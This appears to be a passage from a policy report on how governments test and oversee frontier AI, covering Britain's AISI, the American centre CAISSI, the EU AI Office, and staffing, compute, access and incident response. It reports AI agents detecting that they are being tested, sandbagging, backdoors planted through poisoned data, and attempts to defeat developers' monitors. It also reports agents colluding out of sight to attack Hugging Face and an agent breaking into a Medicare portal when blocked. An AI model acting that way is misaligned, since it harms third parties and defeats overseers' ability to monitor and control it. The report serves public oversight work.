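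- If the test catches 60 per cent of dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance of danger from 20 per cent to about 9 per cent.
- If it catches only 10 per cent, because most dangerous models behave well when they notice a test, a pass lowers the chance to about 18 per cent.

An official who treats the second kind of pass as proof of safety would be better off with no test. AISI's work suggests that models may well notice that they are being tested. In April 2026 it put an AI agent in a sealed environment and tried to hide where the agent was. The agent still identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

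Rare misbehaviour is hard to catch even when a model does not detect that it is being tested. If a model behaved perfectly in 122 runs of an exercise, a statistician could be 95 per cent confident only that it would misbehave in fewer than about 2.4 per cent of similar runs. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 perfect runs, which would cost $5 million at the price of a Zero Energy run. A model that handled a million such tasks a day could still misbehave in 100 of them.

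Reassuring results also go out of date. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported in December 2025 that none of the models AISI had tested showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour, but seven months later Mythos 5 was creating fictitious people online.

These are good reasons to be careful about what a pass means, but they count less against AISI than they might seem, because its best-known results are findings of faults and dangerous abilities. Such a finding is solid evidence that the problem exists, whatever else the test missed. AISI has also refused since its foundation to declare any system safe. Developers have begun to be similarly careful. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its account of the model's abilities and risks, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable. Without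 AISI, more of the reassuring claims the public hears about new models would come from the companies selling those models.

The private results are a bigger worry. If a developer mentions that AISI tested its model, outsiders may not know which dangers AISI looked for or what it found. AISI could reduce this problem by publishing a short summary for every model of what it tested, how much access it had and how long the testing lasted, even when the findings have to stay secret.

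### Has a finding ever stopped a release?

No developer appears to have said publicly that a finding by AISI made it cancel or delay a release. Anthropic held Mythos back on its own judgement and announced this before AISI published anything. On 30 November 2026, the day the government published AISI's letter, Anthropic's chief executive said the company would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to make it safer. Burnham had spoken to him two days earlier. The warning may have influenced the decision, but WSOC-TV reported no link, and Anthropic had already paused work voluntarily that summer.

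GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a model being released after a worrying test. AISI tested it before release and saw it attack software it had no permission to touch, but OpenAI still released it in September. The release was not necessarily reckless, because the public version had filters designed to block such attacks, and AISI said that OpenAI's standard safeguards were meant to stop this behaviour. But AISI also thought that isolation and monitoring might be needed as well, and that both could become less reliable as models improved. It was up to OpenAI to decide whether the safeguards were good enough, and AISI published its findings 25 days after the release.

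## Does an expert institute matter without legal power and independence?

AISI could tell OpenAI what it had found in GPT-6 Astra, but it could not make the company wait. CAISSI, the American testing centre, has respected experts but little money, no law establishing it and no power over developers. The EU's AI Office has had strong legal powers since August 2026, but only a few dozen of its staff evaluate frontier models.

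### The American centre's year

Congress gave CAISSI, then called CAISI, $10 million for the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It also received half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, bringing its total to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. AISI has more than three times as many staff. Even so, Transformer reports that many people rank CAISSI's technical talent among the strongest in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended.

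In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with that company, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Chris Fall replaced him. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would let the centre test their new models before release. Within a week the announcement had disappeared from the department's website, Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). White House officials had ordered its removal while they finished an executive order on AI security.

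Trump signed that order on 2 June. Soon afterwards officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while they put the order into effect. Some of their colleagues were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. The centre carried on testing but stopped publishing the results.

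Fall resigned in July after three months as director of the centre, the government's main AI tester. Collins (2026), in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, reported that nobody had given a reason. The news came in the same week that OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which made the danger the centre studies front-page news. The head of NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, has since also served as its acting director.

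In October the White House planned to take control of three of the centre's senior officials, who would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, CNA reported. About six months earlier, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited both men to help manage the centre. By November officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials said anonymously in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

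### Who decided about Mythos and Fable?

The centre also played little part in the biggest decisions of the summer. The government used export controls to restrict the supply of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to foreigners, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

The Commerce Department formally made the decision on Mythos and Fable, but Transformer describes a contest among people with influence over the president. They included his chief of staff, Susie Wiles; Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent; David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser; and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Lutnick apparently had less influence.

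The centre seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline. Fall was briefed on the model's abilities and later held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access, while an economic adviser, Ryan Baasch, pushed for terms more favourable to the industry. Transformer concluded that the centre's evaluations had little influence on what happened.

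A lack of legal power does not explain this, because the Commerce Department had the authority to block a frontier model. It also employed people who had tested the model, but no rule required the officials who used that authority to listen to them.

The decision was not necessarily wrong. The controls may have been sensible, or Bessent and Wiles may have been right to want them loosened. Because the centre could not publish its assessments, outsiders cannot compare the decision with the evidence or tell whether the centre gave good advice.

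### What Congress has offered the centre

Because no law establishes the centre, a commerce secretary can rename it, change its job or close it. On 25 June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would make the centre permanent. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending bill.

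The bill's sponsor, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, thought $20 million was too little and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, slightly more than AISI receives. He then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew the right figure. Transformer's sources say a House rule also prevented the bill from providing more than $20 million. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

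None of the bills to strengthen the centre had become law by the beginning of December, and any that have not passed when the new Congress sits in January must start again. Democrats won both houses in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Trump can veto what the new Congress passes. An override takes two-thirds of each house, which would require 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate even if every Democrat voted for it. That would be hard to achieve for any law that limits developers. Funding for the centre should be easier to secure, because the committee's Republicans voted for the bill and Kratsios told Congress in July that the centre could use more resources. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity concerned about risks from AI, suggests adding the funding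 to a bill the president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill. The campaign to amend this year's defence bill has mostly concerned exports of AI chips to China.

Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan also wrote the FRONTIER Act, which goes much further. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that it would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Since the election, Trahan has been rewriting it to require more reporting of incidents and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him. The bill would give the secretary the power that CAISSI lacks, but after Mythos it would be sensible to require the secretary to consult the centre before using that power.

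### Europe's legal powers and its 36 evaluators

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on the technology, against developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The office has four main powers:

- It can demand documents and other information. A developer can be fined if its answer is wrong, incomplete or misleading.
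- If the answers are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself and request access to do so.
- It can restrict a model's sale in the EU.
- It can seek fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the EU can evaluate models before release. The maximum fine for a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would be $600 million, 200 times the largest penalty under the Illinois audit law.

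The office employs about 125 people, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, but much of their work concerns other parts of a very long law. The unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). CAISSI is probably about the same size, if AISI has roughly 100 people and more than three times CAISSI's staff.

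In late August the office used its powers for the first time. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of advanced models about their security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data, and mostly concerned copyright. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

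The EU AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews, says that the office had read the documents the companies volunteered and judged them insufficient. This is a modest example of expertise and legal power working together, because the office knew enough to see what was missing and the law let it ask for it. By contrast, when Anthropic withheld a model from Britain's AISI in September, the institute could only ask again.

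Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers those incidents, because they happened during tests, not in products on sale. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, say the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. The Commission says it can act from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. The question matters a great deal for existential risk because companies use their best models internally for months. If Benifei's group is right, the office may have no authority over a dangerous model until its developer decides to sell it.

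Access has been a problem too. The EU needed months to test Mythos after the American export controls, and an EU official admitted that the same could happen again. The official also said that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers on American firms because Europe depends on American technology. As of October, the only enforcement the office had made public was its requests for information, though its powers were less than three months old.

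### Was expertise what made the difference?

The CAISSI case shows that expertise is not enough, because CAISSI had people who could test Mythos, but the officials who made the decision apparently took little notice of them. The European case suggests that legal power is not enough either, because a right to examine a model is of little use without access to it, and 36 people cannot examine many models thoroughly.

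It is harder to show that good decisions require expertise. Testing that would mean comparing how decisions turned out with and without expert advice. Washington decided about Mythos largely without its experts, but nobody knows what would have happened if it had listened to them. The argument for expertise therefore rests mostly on common sense. A Treasury secretary cannot tell from a company's presentation whether a model can break into a bank, so he has to rely on somebody who can.

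The comparison is also imperfect because the United States is home to most of the leading developers, whose executives can call the White House, while the EU regulates them from abroad. Transformer points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This does not prove that the American testers are worse, since it could reflect AISI's larger budget, the upheaval in Washington or what the companies chose to publish.

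AISI has influence without legal power. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, so its findings can reach the prime minister directly. But this arrangement exists only because British ministers want it. Britain and the United States announced their institutes in the same week of 2023, and both institutes relied on developers' consent. Three years later, AISI has the prime minister's attention, while the American centre cannot publish its work. A law would have protected the American centre's existence, but probably not its influence.

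Neither CAISSI nor the AI Office is independent, so they provide little evidence about whether independence matters. CAISSI belongs to a government department, and the AI Office belongs to the Commission, whose leaders also negotiate with Washington over trade. Benifei wants the office to have "operational independence", presumably so that whether it investigates a company does not depend on a trade dispute.

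### Where should the experts work?

Americans have proposed four homes for a body like CAISSI.

| Home | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Standards agency, such as NIST | It can publish findings and work openly with researchers | Leaders may decide without it |
| Security department | It has secret intelligence and staff cleared to read it | The public learns very little |
| White House | Its experts are close to the people who decide | Politicians can suppress or change findings |
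| Independent agency | Politicians cannot easily interfere | They can still ignore it |

The centre is now part of a standards agency in the Commerce Department. The department exists mainly to help the economy grow, so a finding that delays a profitable product puts the centre at odds with it. Some members of Congress have therefore discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, State or War. The Energy Department has national-security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

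OpenAI has lobbied to preserve the centre's role, and the AP reports that the company asked for more funding for the centre. OpenAI may value the centre's skill. It may also prefer testing by a civilian body that cannot block a release over testing by security officials who might. Sacks has warned that overzealous testing by anybody would slow the industry.

The congressman Josh Gottheimer would have the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government secrets, review AI models before release. He argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace it. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the bill he introduced with a Republican colleague on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA access before release, and the agency would have 30 days for its review, with a possible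 30 more. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing a model. But they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, so an understaffed NSA would in effect approve any model it didn't review in time. The reviews would cover hacking and chemical, biological and radiological weapons, but not loss of control.

Security agencies may also be more ready for this work than they were. A former federal official told CyberScoop (*Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*) that intelligence staff had needed a lot of help from the AI companies to examine earlier models, but that the government now felt able to test models itself.

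Supporters of the White House arrangement say it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to decision-makers. The dispute over Mythos supports this argument, since the people with influence over it were mostly in or near the White House.

Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do such work for the public. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, objects to treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. He thinks this approach overshadows AI's risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights, and that the government should openly explain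 decisions that affect the public so much.

The record so far gives reason to worry about secrecy. The administration finished its framework for testing models in August and had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November it refused to hand over key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Governments have good reason to hide the details of a hacking test, because criminals could use them, but it is much harder to see why the rules for testing should be secret. Cairncross, who would bring the centre's experts closer to the president, was one of the officials who told them to stop publishing.

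The critics have not shown that anybody has altered a finding, but even the possibility is damaging. Suppose the centre tests 100 models, 20 of them dangerous, and its tests are always right. If it reports honestly, 80 models pass, all of them safe. If officials turn 15 of the 20 failures into passes, 95 models pass and about 16 per cent of those are dangerous, hardly better than the 20 per cent among untested models. This also hurts the makers of the 80 safe models, because customers have little reason to trust their results. Honest developers should therefore want an independent tester, even a strict one.

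Several Democrats want a separate agency. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed has proposed an independent AI safety agency, and a bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Such an agency would need a new law, which Trump would probably veto, and leaders could still ignore its advice.

A government could reduce that last problem without moving its experts into the leader's office. The US National Transportation Safety Board offers a model. It is independent and cannot order anyone to change anything, but it publishes its findings, and the transportation secretary must answer its recommendations to the department in writing within 90 days. An AI centre could have the same right to publish and to receive an answer, but with a deadline of days and a secret annex for details that would help attackers. One of its senior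 staff could also advise the president, as Leung advises the British prime minister, while the rest stayed under a director whom the White House could not dismiss after only four days in the job.

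## Can governments get the staff, computing power and model access they need?

Even an independent institute would have to hire researchers whom AI companies also want, pay for long tests and get access to the models. The practical objection to government capacity is that the state can't keep up on any of these three needs. Money can solve much of the staffing and testing problem. Access is harder, because a government can't buy it from a company that doesn't want to sell.

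### Competing for researchers

*Research Scientist*, an AISI job advertisement, lists a salary of £65,000 to £145,000. The top figure is about $194,000, almost the same as the 2025 cap of $195,200 on the main American federal pay scale. That year Anthropic advertised research engineering jobs in San Francisco at more than $300,000, not counting any shares. Geoghegan, Bulman and Ramalho da Silva report in *Blair bids to build own AI tools to rival Palantir* that a think tank, the Tony Blair Institute, also pays more than these government salaries, with top earners in its AI unit making up to £370,000.

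AISI needed exemptions to pay as much as it does. According to its job advertisement *About The AI Security Institute*, its research posts are outside the government's usual pay framework for digital and data staff. AISI also pays a "technical talent allowance" that can more than double the base salary. For the lowest grade in *Cyber Security researcher*, another AISI advertisement, the base salary is £35,720 and the allowance is between £29,280 and £39,280. The employer's pension contribution of almost 29 per cent applies only to the base salary.

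Hiring rules have loosened too. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, the former AISI adviser Peter Wallich describes a pilot of "Class Approvals", which let AISI hire faster while keeping its standards for interviews and oversight. AISI can also sponsor visas for technical staff of almost any nationality.

Security vetting is harder to speed up. Ordinary clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. AISI asks recruits to stay for at least 24 months, so a researcher who moves to Britain for a two-year post might not qualify for clearance until the post ends. Not every role needs clearance, but Wallich says the rules can stop experts from sharing their technical knowledge in classified settings. He also thinks name-blind recruitment, though well meant, can make it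 harder to recognise people with rare skills.

Short stays can make the pay gap less of an obstacle, since a researcher may accept a lower salary for two years but not for a career. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, told Congress that the American centre should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", FedScoop reported. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, advertised a post as a loan or secondment of 12 to 24 months. People who arrive this way know the latest methods. But an institute of 100 people who each stayed two years would have to hire 50 a year to stay the same size, and each would leave with knowledge that the institute had paid for.

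AISI has recruited well so far. In the few months to February 2024, it took on 23 researchers and hired leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, and it has grown a great deal since. Wallich says a sense of mission can attract strong technical people despite the constraints. But headcount can grow even while the most experienced staff are leaving, and the public evidence about departures is mostly individual cases. For example, Wallich now works for an American non-profit, and the American centre lost two directors between April and July 2026.

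Britain could afford to pay researchers more. An extra £150,000 a year for each of 50 researchers would cost £7.5 million, about 11 per cent of AISI's annual budget. The obstacle is more political than financial, because those researchers would then earn far more than the prime minister. The American centre would find higher pay harder to afford. An extra $150,000 a year for each of 30 people would cost $4.5 million, nearly half of the $10 million that Congress gives it each year.

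### What a cheap test misses

AI models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and developers charge customers by the token. An AI agent working on a hard problem uses tokens to plan, run commands, check the results and try again. Testers usually limit how many tokens it may use. If the agent reaches the limit, they record a failure, even though it might have succeeded with more.

AISI's July 2026 briefing, *More compute, more capability*, reports what happened when its researchers raised the token limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI up to 100 tasks from each of five public tests, covering software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Each model attempted every task ten times, five with feedback on whether each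 submitted answer was right and five without. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. The token limit for each attempt ranged from 5 million to 30 million depending on the test, which was 10 to 1,000 times the usual limit. The researchers also used results from two of AISI's hacking tests, which had limits of 50 million and 100 million tokens.

The larger limits made a big difference in most subjects:

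- On software tasks, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 per cent.
- About 8 per cent of AISI's short hacking tasks fell only after a model had at least 10 million tokens to spend, and some took up to 50 million.
- No model finished The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, with a limit below 30 million.
- For the best models, the length of hacking task that a model could complete 80 per cent of the time rose from roughly 2 hours of expert human work to 14 hours when the limit rose from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million.

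The limit also affects how fast AI seems to be improving, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, the trend in hacking ability was about 60 per cent steeper at the higher limit. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, the length of task that models could complete was doubling every 40 to 50 days, compared with 67 to 91 days in the cheaper tests. A government that saved money on testing could therefore underestimate the danger and overestimate the time it had left to prepare.

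On the medical test, every model stopped improving within the usual token limit. Extra tokens seem to help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it crashes. In the hacking tests, the models received confirmation when they succeeded, which could make the results look too alarming, although a real hacker usually knows when a break-in has worked.

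As a rough estimate, testing one model thoroughly on AISI's 71 short hacking tasks would cost up to $89,000. This assumes five attempts at each task, 50 million tokens per attempt (at most 17.75 billion in total) and an average price of $5 per million tokens. At the old limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the cost would be about $4,400. Testing 15 models a year for this one kind of danger would cost up to $1.3 million. AISI can easily afford that, but it would take 13 per cent of the American centre's annual funding.

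Testers can also use computing power more efficiently. AISI has published a tool that runs a test only until the estimate is precise enough. It is also trying to predict from small runs what a model would do with a lot of computing power.

A government does not need to match AI companies' spending to test their products. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* reports that Anthropic had more than $12 billion in operating expenses last year, about 15 times the UK's $800 million package. But most of a developer's costs come from building models and running them for customers, and testers need only a tiny share of that computing power.

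### What testers are allowed to see

Testers with ordinary access to a model can see how it responds to a normal customer. They can also try to trick it into explaining how to make a weapon and measure how long that takes, but if it refuses, they can't tell what it is able to do.

Testers can measure a model's underlying abilities if they can have its safeguards removed, so AISI tests models with some safety filters disabled. These tests show what a criminal could do with a stolen model or a new way past the filters. However, a model could still pass as harmless by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

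Access to a model's internal workings might expose sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. As a model runs, it produces huge numbers of intermediate calculations, which researchers can search for patterns that accompany deception. AISI has compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging. Such methods are still immature, so even full access would not guarantee a correct answer.

Testers can also use training records to check whether the developer trained the model on their test problems. The records could help them find a backdoor, which is a hidden fault that makes a model misbehave only when it sees a particular phrase. Testers who don't know the phrase could ask a million questions without finding the fault, but the training data might contain the documents that caused it. Joint work by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested that planting such documents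 may be easier than people had believed.

The right to see any of this varies greatly between governments.

| Access | Britain | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use after release | Open to any customer | Open to any customer | Open to any customer |
| Use with safeguards removed | Developer's consent | Developer's consent | The AI Office can demand access |
| Internal workings and training records | Developer's consent | Developer's consent | The AI Office can demand documents and seek access to source code |
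| Models used only inside the company | Developer's consent | Developer's consent, plus summaries for California | Lawyers disagree |

AISI calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary collaborations". They have benefited AISI, including by letting it examine Claude Opus 4.5 before its release. But in September 2026 Anthropic could still withhold a model. Models with public weights are a partial exception, since anybody can study their workings and remove their safeguards, though their developers usually keep the training records private.

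The last row of the table may matter most for existential risk, because a model that escaped control while only its developer was using it might never reach outside testers. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Officials can learn from these summaries what a company believes, but the summaries give them no way to check it. AISI has come somewhat closer to checking. In July 2026 it reported on its attempts to defeat the monitoring systems that developers use to watch AI agents inside their own companies. A public institute should do this kind of work, but AISI could do it only because the companies agreed.

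### Staff and gifts from the companies

An institute that relies on companies for access to their models may hesitate to offend them. This can lead to regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. Capture can happen without bribery if officials adopt the industry's view of what is reasonable, or avoid quarrels for fear of losing early access to the next model.

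Jobs can have the same effect. The American centre's head of AI safety came from OpenAI, and the director whom the White House removed in April came from Anthropic. People also move from government to AI companies. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, now leads international affairs at Anthropic, according to *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026). Such moves need not be improper, but officials who hope for one may be lenient with a future employer. Short tours of duty increase this risk because, at any given time, many officials will soon need a new job.

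Gifts also link governments to AI companies. In October 2026, Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up vaccine development. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reports that the government will provide £100 million, OpenAI has promised another £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. The two companies will therefore provide up to two-thirds of the lab's announced resources.

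A model credit is a voucher for the donor's product. It probably costs the donor less than its face value, and if the laboratory builds its tools around one company's model, it will find it expensive to switch. The laboratory will be an independent non-profit and will not decide whether models are safe to sell, so the conflict of interest is smaller than it would be at AISI. But if a donor's model were dangerously good at designing pathogens, the laboratory's scientists would be among the best people to warn about it, and doing so would mean criticising a company that supplied their equipment.

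AISI has a milder version of the same problem. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the supporters of AISI's alignment grants, alongside charities and public bodies from Canada and Australia.

The best reply to concerns about conflicts of interest is that expertise is scarce. Few people have trained a frontier model, and nearly all of them learned how at a developer. A government that refused to hire anyone who had worked at one would avoid conflicts of interest, but its testers would not know where to look for problems. It can instead manage the conflicts by having recruits sell their shares and stay out of decisions about their former employer. The biosecurity laboratory could design its tools to work with several companies' models, and ministers could set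 aside money to replace the credits if a donor withdrew them.

A waiting period before staff join a developer would also help, because testers would have less to gain by pleasing the companies, but it would deter recruits unless the government paid them to wait. If 20 people left AISI each year and each received a year's salary of £120,000, this would cost £2.4 million, less than 4 per cent of the budget, which seems a fair price.

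AISI's public record shows little sign of capture so far. It published the embarrassing results on GPT-6 Astra even though OpenAI was supporting its grants. Its decisions not to publish are harder to judge.

### Officials who use AI to keep up

If AI speeds up the companies' work, officials who do everything by hand will fall further behind. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) argued that the US government should therefore adopt AI itself, partly to cope with existential threats from the technology. At the time, private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and the Defense Department held 70 to 90 per cent of federal AI contracts. Vaintrob imagined NIST using AI to test new models quickly, and trade officials using it to monitor compliance with export controls.

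Her most persuasive argument is that a government that resists AI for years may adopt it in a rush after a crisis, with no time to test the systems and few people who understand them. Adopting AI gradually lets officials make their mistakes on less important work.

The Tony Blair Institute went further in September 2026. In a report described in The National's *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair* (2026), it proposed putting AI systems at the centre of government to identify threats and simulate the effects of policies before ministers commit to them. Ministers would still make the decisions. The institute has a commercial interest in the proposal, since Geoghegan and colleagues found that it was building AI tools for political leaders and hoped to sell them to governments. The proposal may work better for ordinary policy than for existential risk. Officials can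 check a simulated change in bus fares against the results of earlier changes, but they cannot check a simulated loss of control over AI in this way because none has happened.

Reading test records is a more promising use of AI, because people can check the results. If 50 of an institute's 10,000 records of AI agents contain serious misbehaviour, staff who have time to read 100 records at random have about a 39 per cent chance of finding even one of the 50. An AI that read all the records and caught 80 per cent of the bad ones would find 40. AISI already uses AI in similar ways. Its researchers have used frontier models to search its testing platform for security weaknesses, and in the experiment on token limits an OpenAI model graded some of the answers, including answers by other OpenAI models. This grading was fairly safe, because the model had expert answers or doctors' marking guides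 to follow.

Letting a model judge whether its successor was trustworthy would be much less safe. The two might share a blind spot, in which case the AI reader in the example would miss all 50 bad records and report that everything was fine. A model might also help another hide its behaviour. AISI took this possibility seriously enough to test whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Vaintrob also warned that whoever controls a government's AI systems could quietly influence its decisions, and that relying on these systems could weaken oversight of the companies that supply them.

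Officials can reduce these dangers by using models from more than one developer, reading a random sample of the records themselves and planting known faults to see whether the AI finds them. They should also be able to do the most urgent work without AI, because a developer might withdraw its model during a dispute, or the model might be the cause of the emergency.

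## What would a government need if an AI system caused or threatened a catastrophe?

A test can show that a model is able to break into a hospital's computers. If a model does break in, somebody has to notice, work out what is happening and stop it while patients still need treatment. AI testers can help, but most of the work falls to network engineers, hospital managers, police, diplomats and ministers.

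The response has five steps, and at each of them a government can do something that no company can.

1. Detection. Each victim sees only its own broken system. In one recent attack, fridges at several British meat suppliers heated up overnight because hackers had targeted software that supermarkets use across Europe, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). A government can combine such reports with secret intelligence and recognise a common cause.
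2. Notification. The developer or the victim has to tell people who can act. Some would rather keep quiet, and only a law can oblige all of them to report.
3. Diagnosis. Officials need to know whether a criminal, a foreign state or an AI system acting on its own is responsible. With the right legal powers, they can demand records from several companies at once.
4. Containment. A company can disconnect its own machines. A government can order other people to disconnect theirs, and can ask foreign governments to do the same.
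5. Recovery. Somebody has to decide whether hospitals or banks get scarce engineers first. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) summarises British guidance that advises organisations to restore a minimum level of service before they rebuild everything else.

### How long the warnings took in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July began inside OpenAI. About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate through a message board, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. They exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days without anybody noticing, and about 700 of them carried out the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Fortune's coverage of it, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and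 moved to contain them.

Three weeks before that attack, an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from nearly 100 pages of official emails and text messages. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get private data from one health agency, it turned to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password, then read parts of some internal files and created a small test file.

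| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal (Australian dates) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack begins | 11 July | 19 June |
| Victim knows | By 16 July, day 5 | 11 September, day 84 |
| Developer knows | 20 July, day 9 | By 12 August, day 54 |
| Public knows of the break-in | 16 July, day 5 | 24 September, day 97 |

OpenAI emailed the Australian agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. (Press reports date the breach to 18 June, which would make it 84 days, but their dates mix American and Australian time.) The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute heard about the breach only on 19 September. A ministerial adviser had suggested telling the institute early the next week, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

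Faster notice would have done little to reduce the damage. The attack on Hugging Face ended three days before the company announced it. A government that asked every large developer on 16 July to search its records might have identified OpenAI's agents a few days sooner, and OpenAI could then have contained them sooner. In the Australian case, Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that ministers called the impact minor, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had opened patient records. But the security hole stayed open for 88 days, and a criminal could have found it too. If OpenAI had sent its email on 12 August and the agency had reacted at the same speed, the portal would have gone offline about four weeks earlier.

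Early notice could have been more valuable as a warning. The Medicare breach happened 22 days before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had noticed it at once, it would have learned that its agents might break into other people's computers when blocked, and it could have tightened its July test. Instead, it found the breach in a review it started after the Hugging Face attack. A duty to report within 24 hours of discovery would have removed about four weeks of the delay in Australia, but not the weeks before OpenAI knew. Developers also need to monitor running agents, as AISI learned from its own accident the same summer.

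### Who has to report an incident?

Britain's main answer is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was due back in the House of Lords on 7 December. Organisations it covers would have to send a first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Both the regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) would receive the notices. The duty would also cover serious intrusions that have not yet disrupted a service. Felix, in *Building a resilient nation*, puts the maximum fine at £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover.

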